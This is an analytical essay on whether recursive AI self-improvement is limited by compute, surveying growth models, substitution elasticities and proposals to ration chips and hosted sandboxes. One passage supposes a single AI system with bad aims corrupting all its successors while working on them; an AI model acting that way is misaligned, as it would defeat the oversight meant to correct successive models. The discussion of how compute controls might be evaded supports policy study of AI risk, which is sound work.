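# Recursive self-improvement as a compute-bound process, and whether controlling chips and execution sandboxes could slow it

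## Recursive self-improvement, the compute it uses, and the case for controlling it

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems improves the methods, tools or training used to build the next. This is already happening in part, as AI companies use their own models to write code, set up experiments and read the results. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports a claim by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The work uses a great deal of computation on specialised chips. One argument for restraint is that if these chips are scarce, restricting them should slow the process.

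The idea is about sixty years old. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

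Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, turned this into a scenario about software. His default case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was a single "seed" AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent very fast. He used the term "recursive self-enhancement" there. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit his writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularizing "recursive self-improvement". By 2008 he sharply distinguished inventions such as agriculture, which freed some people to invent full time, from a program that rewrites its own source code. Hardware had a secondary role in his account. His 2001 list of reasons why an AI might improve quickly included the ability to add computing power and the speed of transistors over neurons.

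Today's systems fit the picture of a self-editing program poorly. The abilities of a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude, are mostly in its weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step during training and no programmer writes. An AI system can propose a better way of arriving at those numbers, but somebody still has to run the training. This is why compute, once peripheral to accounts of recursive self-improvement, is now central to them.

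### Four claims under one name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for several things, and the case for control looks different for each.

The mildest form of recursive self-improvement is AI helping with AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides that research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It treats automation as a matter of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

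Full automation is a much stronger claim, and some authors reserve the term for it. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, define a similar threshold as the point where AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. A company past that threshold might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Some evidence suggests that AI can write most of the code and still be far from full automation. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents (models that work toward a goal in steps, writing and running code) received the research questions of unpublished conference papers, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at choosing which hypotheses to test and at recognising when an approach had failed. Salvaggio's explanation is that recent training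 has favoured tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics, and that skill at these does not necessarily carry over to the rest of research. The test was small, though, and results of this kind quickly become outdated. Chan and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting an automated AI researcher by 2028.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find or some necessary input may run short. Good passes over this difficulty when he writes "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that present feedback is too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

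Strictly defined, an intelligence explosion is AI capability going to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, because the mathematical model would stop matching reality first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use the phrase more loosely for any very fast progress driven by three feedback loops: AI writing better AI software, AI designing better chips, and AI and robots producing more chips. If the software loop alone is enough, on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. This version should worry anyone who hopes to control AI through hardware, because it needs no additional chips.

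Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone has room to improve by roughly 13 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion. They start from about 10^24 arithmetic operations for a human lifetime of learning and suppose a future model that takes 10^29 to train. If the model's operations are about as useful as the brain's, better software could close that gap of five orders of magnitude. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than evolution found, add between four and twelve more, for a total of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. They call this a rough research note, and a range that wide is closer to a guess than a measurement. They also estimate only how far software could improve, not how fast. Still, if the truth lies anywhere in that range, a fixed number of chips would not by itself cap what AI can do.

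The case for slowing the loop does not depend on an explosion in either sense. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration, which would bring ten years' worth of progress every year.

### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or a TPU (tensor processing unit, Google's design). A neural network computes its output mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator can do thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. "Compute" means the amount of such calculation, and AI research uses it in three ways.

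Suppose an AI system is researching whether a change to the training procedure would produce a better model. It uses inference compute, the computation that runs a trained model, to read earlier results, reason about them and write the code. To test the change, it trains several small models with it and several without it, which takes experiment compute. If the change works, the company uses it to train its next full-sized model, which takes training compute.

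The same chips can often serve all three purposes, so a company can move them to wherever they help most. But the three uses limit progress in different ways. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock, as Chan and colleagues observe, for as long as there is compute to run them. Those copies might then have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and a good idea, once tested, still needs a training run. Cunningham and colleagues treat each kind of compute as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and data. If human judgement or good data turned out to be the scarcest input, extra chips would speed up progress very little, and removing some might not slow it much.

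As algorithmic efficiency improves, reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute, so the same supply of compute can produce more capable models. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

An AI agent also needs somewhere to run the code it writes. An execution sandbox is an isolated computing environment for this purpose, with or without accelerators. A hosted sandbox is one the user rents from an outside provider.

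### Weights and tooling

AI can help change a model's weights or change the tooling around them, and these two ways of improving AI need very different amounts of compute. Changing the weights requires training and therefore accelerators, in very large numbers for a leading model. Tooling includes the prompts that instruct a model, the scaffold (the surrounding program that supplies it with tools and memory, also called a harness), the kernels (low-level routines that carry out the arithmetic on a chip) and the ordinary code of a research project. An agent can rewrite a prompt or a scaffold with some inference and a few tests. Fine-tuning, a further and usually much shorter round of training on an existing model, needs more compute than that but less than training a leading model.

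Redesigning a scaffold is the self-improvement loop that uses the least compute, and it is also the fastest. Ord estimates that a loop running through a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. A loop through better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, takes months, while redesigning a scaffold can take seconds. If the gains from such short cycles could compound indefinitely, limiting chips would do little to slow self-improvement.

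Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while its weights stay the same might make some gains, but that these would soon run out, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research. Yudkowsky made a similar concession in a discussion with the economist Robin Hanson under the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, using the example of a self-optimising compiler. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and one that optimises programs can be run on its own source code. The new compiler runs faster but makes the same optimisations as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing. Any recursive loop will stall in this way if its output is flat or bounded.

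Both arguments are based on reasoning about structure, not on measurements, and they apply best to a scaffold around a fixed model. Improvements to kernels and research code are harder to dismiss. A faster kernel gets more calculation out of the same chips, and a company can use the gain to run experiments or train the next model. Tooling work that needs little compute can therefore contribute to the compute-heavy loop of improving the weights. Restrictions on accelerators would affect training and experiments most, and would barely affect the rewriting of prompts and code, most of which needs only access to a model and an ordinary processor.

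### The argument for control

Ord gives several reasons for slowing recursive self-improvement. Faster AI research would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave less chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful ones. A company's lead of a few months could grow into a decisive one. And a single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all of its successors if it worked on them.

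Chan and colleagues are more guarded and regard the overall effect of acceleration as unclear, because it would bring forward the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and defensive uses might gain more than offensive ones. The argument below therefore concerns what control could achieve and leaves open how much of it would be wise.

Compute is an attractive target for control because chips are physical objects. Ideas and code are easy to copy, but a chip can be in only one place and can do only a limited amount of work per second. An older reason for doubting this approach is Yudkowsky's 2001 advice that designers assume nobody could forcibly constrain an AI or count on shutting it down. The compute argument concerns an earlier stage, when people still decide who gets the hardware. It has four premises.

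1. The loop needs compute that thinking cannot replace. This would be false if more or cleverer AI researchers could reach the same results with far fewer trial runs, by choosing experiments better or by working out on paper what people now have to test. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the rest; above 1 they are substitutes. Even an easy substitution would not make chips irrelevant at once, because an artificial researcher's thinking is itself inference compute. It would matter most if each round of research also made that thinking much cheaper.

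2. Developers reach this compute through chips and execution environments that others can identify and meter. The premise fails if enough of the work can move to hardware that nobody tracks, such as chips already sold or small clusters scattered among many owners. It also fails if a provider can count the hours a customer uses but cannot tell research on new AI from everyday business. Gains that come from tooling alone would slip past a meter on accelerators altogether.

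3. Someone can refuse or ration that access. A government might block the export of chips. A cloud company might work under a know-your-customer rule, a duty to identify its customers and, in some proposals, to report certain uses. An AI company might accept a research-compute cap, which limits how much of its compute it may spend on making its models more capable. The hard case is a company that owns its chips, runs its own sandboxes and means to go faster. No supplier stands between that company and its hardware, so the premise fails there unless the company restrains itself or a government is willing and able to compel it.

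4. Rationing would slow the loop for a useful time before savings and evasion undo it. The 700-fold gain over seven years gives a feel for the savings: it works out at about 2.5 times a year, a pace at which a developer could make up for a halved training budget in roughly nine months. That is probably too pessimistic about control. The yardstick is a very modest model, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so a restriction that also reduced experiments should slow the savings themselves. Evasion works in the other direction, through smuggled chips, accounts under false names or a move to a country without the rule. The premise is false if these together restore the old pace before anyone has used the delay for safety research or for preparing institutions.

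## How compute enters the feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement depends on chips at several points, and a shortage at one may slow the process much more than a shortage at another. Economists study these links with growth models, which describe how research affects the productivity of later research. Cunningham and colleagues start with a model without AI and add one link at a time, which makes it fairly easy to see where compute enters.

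### Research without AI

Their starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

pace of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute. L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, a lab would need four times as many researchers to double the pace at which A grows. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, doubling A also doubles that pace, so a fixed staff keeps raising efficiency by the same percentage each year. At any β above 0, the staff's percentage gains shrink over time.

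The exponents λ and 1−β are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. (The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a different number.)

If β = 0.5 and staff is fixed, doubling efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 41% (a factor of √2). But because efficiency itself has doubled, its percentage growth rate falls by 29%. For the growth rate to rise with no new staff, 1−β would have to exceed 1, which means that ideas would have to become easier to find as the field matured. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that puts this elasticity well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has taken ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find no acceleration from this effect alone.

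### The loop through capability

AI adds a second route by which today's efficiency affects tomorrow's research. A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, and a more capable model is more help with finding the next improvement. Call q the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and p the percentage rise in the pace of research from a 1% rise in capability. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises the pace by p × q per cent through this loop, on top of its direct effect. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the total elasticity to exceed 1:

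(1−β) + p × q > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides leaves p × q > β, which means the help from better AI has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β = 0.5 and p × q = 0.4, progress would slow down even though AI would contribute a good deal to research. At p × q = 0.5, progress would settle into steady exponential growth, and above 0.5 it would accelerate without additional staff or chips.

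The condition describes only one moment, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, the total would fall only by half. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If kernels already achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, better ones can at most double it. This limits the tooling gains that could continue despite a chip restriction, at least those from kernels.

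An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving much at work that is harder to verify. The feedback loop through research requires only skill at optimising algorithms, so gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for some time with little visible effect on the wider economy.

### Where each kind of compute enters

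If the supply of chips is fixed, compute affects the condition above only through p and q, which can shrink as the rest of the system outgrows the hardware.

Experiment compute affects p, the link from capability to research. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, a better model's extra ideas soon only add to the queue of experiments waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10%.

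Inference compute affects the same link, because it determines how many copies of an AI researcher can run and for how long. Researchers, human or artificial, can partly offset a shortage by making models need less compute, so that the same chips support more AI labour. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop and show that it could cause acceleration even where the loop through capability alone would not.

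They also think the inference loop is currently weak. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are suggestive at best.

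Training compute affects q, the link from efficiency to capability. Forecasters often multiply efficiency by training compute and call the product effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that physical training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of about three, so effective compute grows more than tenfold. If multiplying the two is right, a lab with no new chips can get the same benefit from better algorithms as from more compute.

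It may not be right. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements have paid off mainly in large training runs. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. With T = 100 and A = 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 raises it to 10,000. Doubling A again changes nothing, because the lab lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. In such a world a hard limit on training compute would eventually stop capability from rising, however clever the research became.

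A good reply, raised in the same appendix, is that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept getting more chips and had no reason to look for anything else. A lab with fixed hardware would search for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. The historical record does not show how far this search would get, because leading developers have never had to do it for long.

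Human labour and data, the other possible bottlenecks, also affect p and q. If AI takes over most research tasks but lacks the judgement for the rest, or if capability depends on data that nobody can produce quickly, p or q will fall even if chips are plentiful.

### The loop through money

The discussion so far has held chips fixed, as theorists do to isolate the effect of software. In practice, better models earn more money, and AI companies spend it on more chips. This economic loop is already running at individual companies, whether or not AI has affected GDP.

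Revenue can strengthen the software loop by paying for experiments and for AI researchers. It can also buy training compute and data, which raise capability without any new algorithm. Under simplifying assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues show that the whole system accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and all these channels add up to more than 1. It could therefore accelerate even if the strength of the software loop alone were well below 1.

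*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time, within six years. In the paper's model, bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances quickly enough.

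Ord doubts that singular growth is so easy to reach. He argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent models of this kind neglect the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth cannot become singular unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which seems hard to achieve in any loop that includes building data centres and chip factories. Long generation times are much less of an obstacle to milder acceleration, and Ord identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote.

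Events outside the laboratory could also slow the economic loop. Money for chips comes largely from investors who expect future revenue, so the loop could slow if their expectations fell. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. For anyone who wants to control compute, the obvious place to act is the purchase of hardware. A company under a limit on chip purchases could still spend its revenue on staff and data, but it could no longer use that revenue to fund a larger training run.

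### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the software loop alone, because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. Let u be the percentage rise in effort from a 1% rise in capability. Then p equals λ × u, and the condition p × q > β becomes:

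(λ/β) × u × q > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort rises by 1%. The estimate comes from historical growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff numbers at leading labs and the supply of chips. If tripling the effort every year was just enough to keep efficiency growing steadily, the extra effort must have offset the growing difficulty of research. The return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

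The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability as a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 is associated with a gain of roughly 6.5 points. If efficiency and compute are interchangeable, the same increase in efficiency adds as many points, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5. On this scale, q is 6.5 and u is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. The loop then sustains itself if u exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%.

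If a model that scores one ECI point higher adds 15% to research effort, efficiency eventually rises by about 15%. That is worth roughly one more ECI point, so the cycle can repeat at full strength. If the extra point added only 5% to effort, the next gain would be about a third of a point and the effect would die away.

Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of Sonnet's release did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

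The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point over the same interval. Labour is also only part of what research uses, so faster staff do not increase research effort proportionally. In addition, the survey behind the fourfold figure appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the one that supplied the 16 points.

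An average can hide a steep rise, though. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the future depends on the effect of the next point. In a note published by METR (2026), the AI-evaluation organisation where two of the economists work, those two call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

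The weakest input by far is u, the amount that one more unit of capability adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it, and the survey is a poor stand-in. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating u from the share of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers. They multiply this share by a measure of how well capability substitutes for extra copies of a model, which older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI inference would have to be about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the entire budget would fall just short. This is only weak reassurance, because the older studies predate today's agents and no lab publishes the spending share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1% to grow so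 much, so it may still be modest even though it is growing very fast.

The return to research is also uncertain. Estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5 times at small scale, counting only pretraining, to ten times for everything that goes into a model. If the tenfold figure were right and nothing else changed, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% that the survey implies. At 1.5 times, the threshold would be about 42%. The growth of research effort is uncertain as well. It may now exceed threefold a year because of the recent surge in inference, which would raise the threshold. The value of q is the best measured of the three, although it assumes that efficiency and training compute are interchangeable. The calculation is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to support a strong conclusion.

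### When thinking and experiments trade off

A single number for u also conceals what happens when AI labour grows and experiment compute does not. To show this, economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for AI research. With E for experiment compute and L for all research labour, human and artificial, it can take this form:

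R = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, E is compute, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. As σ approaches 0, effort depends only on the scarcer input. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = E^α × L^(1−α). At very high σ, effort approaches a weighted sum of the two inputs.

Suppose compute and research labour both start at 1 and have equal weight (α = 0.5), and compute stays fixed while research labour grows. The following multiples of research effort are illustrative, calculated from the formula and not based on any paper's estimates.

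| Research labour grows | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the tenfold case is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labour shrinks only the second part of the sum, so effort can never exceed 1/0.5, or twice its original level. The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. It would be 5 at α = 0.2 and 1.25 at α = 0.8.

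At first, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to effort whatever the value of σ. After the tenfold increase, another 1% adds about 0.09% at σ = 0.5 and 0.76% at σ = 2. Data from the early stages of automation might therefore look much the same whether compute is about to become a bottleneck or never will.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. They assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers and let the number of copies grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, as each copy becomes cheaper to run. In the notation of the Jones equation, explosive growth then requires:

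- β < 0 if σ is below 1,
- (1−α) × λ > β if σ is exactly 1,
- λ > β if σ is above 1.

If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many copies there are, and growth could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, compute is no longer a bottleneck, and whether growth keeps accelerating depends on whether λ/β exceeds 1. The historical estimate is about 1, right on the boundary. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, that estimate is half of what is needed.

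The answer thus depends heavily on σ, and Whitfill and Wu get one estimate above 1 and one below it from the same companies. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now think it is unclear whether the function has this shape, because nobody understands well how humans and AI systems differ as researchers.

### More copies or more tasks

The formula above treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. This seems implausible for AI research. In a more general setting, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on three things: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

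Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a similar approach to AI research itself. Capability means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed stock of inference compute must cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

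Tadepalli calculates a return for each of the two, and each return must exceed 1. Efficiency has improved by about 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (a doubling would be 0.69), and research staff have grown by about 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. This is close to the return to research in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, because both divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs.

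The return on capability takes more steps to estimate. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and assumes a distribution of task lengths in which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45. METR's test tasks have a clearer scope than real research and are scored automatically, so this estimate could easily be too high.

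Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the spread reflects little more than the range of published estimates. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of cases. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. Estimates of that rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

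These results conflict less with those of Cunningham and colleagues than they appear to. The 9% figure concerns how much AI has recently added to research that people still lead, while Tadepalli's conditions apply to the long run, as AI takes over nearly all the tasks. A loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and still pass the threshold later.

Tadepalli concludes that a policymaker who wants to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency, since at the central estimate, reducing its return by about 6% would rule out an explosion. Efficiency comes from ideas and code, so it is hard to see how a policy could do this directly. Neither condition includes the size of the chip stock, so in this model a smaller stock of inference compute would slow research without changing whether it eventually accelerates.

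That last result depends on a large omission, which Tadepalli acknowledges. The model includes only inference compute and assumes that AI researchers never wait for chips to test their ideas. It also omits factors that would make an explosion more likely, such as full automation and AI with better research judgement than any person. But accounting for experiment compute could plausibly reverse the central estimate. If it counts as a research input, inputs have grown at about 1.15 a year, a value that Tadepalli includes only as the top of the range, instead of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives a return on efficiency of 0.8, too low for an explosion.

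## Whether more AI researchers can make up for less compute

How much a shortage of experiment compute would hold back AI researchers depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI research. The available evidence is one statistical study of AI companies and figures from other industries, and people have long disagreed about whether those figures apply to AI research.

### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

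Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what AI companies chose to buy. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily swap one for the other should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. A company that needs them in fixed proportions should have barely changed its mix. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, the relationship is:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

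E is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. σ is the slope of the line fitted to the data.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gives fewer than 30 observations, one per company per year, and many involve guesswork. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from product and operations staff. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu price compute at what each company's cloud provider charged for the GPUs the company was probably using.

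Research compute is the least reliable data series, because companies rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu calculate it by dividing Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three, since the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They apply that ratio to all four companies in every year.

The baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to about 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not hold back a company with plenty of AI researchers for long.

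### Counting experiments instead of chips

The second version of the model addresses a reasonable worry that, as leading models grow, experiments may have to grow too to be informative about the next model. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They also allow for extrapolation from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. This multiplier doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant.

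This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

Both versions use the same history, in which companies put a growing share of their spending into compute. Whether σ comes out high or low depends on whether the useful unit of research is an arithmetic operation or an experiment near the size of the leading models. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. Each operation is then ten times cheaper, but a frontier experiment is ten times more expensive. If the unit is an operation, companies are shifting their budgets towards something that is getting cheaper, which means they are substituting compute for researchers and σ is high. If it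 is a frontier experiment, they are spending a growing share on something that is getting more expensive, so they evidently cannot do without it and σ is low.

The second version adds training compute to the regression, which should not have changed σ if the baseline were right. σ did change, which is evidence against the baseline. But the second version assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu concede that the resulting estimate of σ could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit to the data is weak evidence for this version.

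The baseline estimate is also less stable than it looks. It drops to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would mean that a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. The frontier version stays near or below zero in every check. It seems to describe research at large companies better, but the data are too thin to put much trust in either estimate.

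### The case that the bottleneck is weak

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, responds to an older form of the objection, which uses estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. Writers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, the production function implies the following ceilings on the pace of research (Davidson gives values of ρ, which are converted here to σ).

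| σ | Fastest possible pace, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Davidson understands that economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at between roughly 2 and 100 times. He finds most of that range hard to believe. He thinks that if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived tomorrow, they would surely speed up progress more than tenfold on existing chips, and probably more than thirtyfold. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save, so manufacturing data probably overstate the bottleneck. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

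Davidson's reasons are sensible, but his intuition about speed is really an intuition about σ, and nobody has seen research done with anything like that ratio of thinking to computing. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

A second argument is that AI researchers could also become smarter and faster, whereas economic estimates of σ come from changes in the number of workers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, but eight guesses are weak evidence. Current agents also seem weakest at choosing which hypotheses to test, the skill that would save the most compute. Agents in the study that Salvaggio describes failed at this, though that could change quickly.

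The note's strongest argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The input that sceptics treat as fixed therefore grows as the software improves. Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the number of these stays the same because better algorithms make trial runs and full-sized runs more productive in the same proportion. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. Davidson also argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson says it did not.

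That last point is hard to dismiss, but it depends on the disputable assumption that the measured progress came from researchers' ideas and would have happened without the growth in compute.

Davidson also argues that bottlenecks weaken with time. He draws on Charles Jones's hypothesis that when many new workers arrive, they at first lack equipment, but firms later find production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. In an ordinary economy this may take decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They would also need only one good route around the bottleneck, such as scaffolding, better data or small-scale experiments. The timescale is doubtful, because working out a new way to do research may itself take experiments. Ord argues that gains from scaffolding soon run out, which would rule out that route but not the others.

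In the extreme case, enough AI researchers could work out a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning alone and would need no experiments. This is valid as a logical point about σ, but it would not get around a chip shortage, because the reasoning would use far more chip time than running the network.

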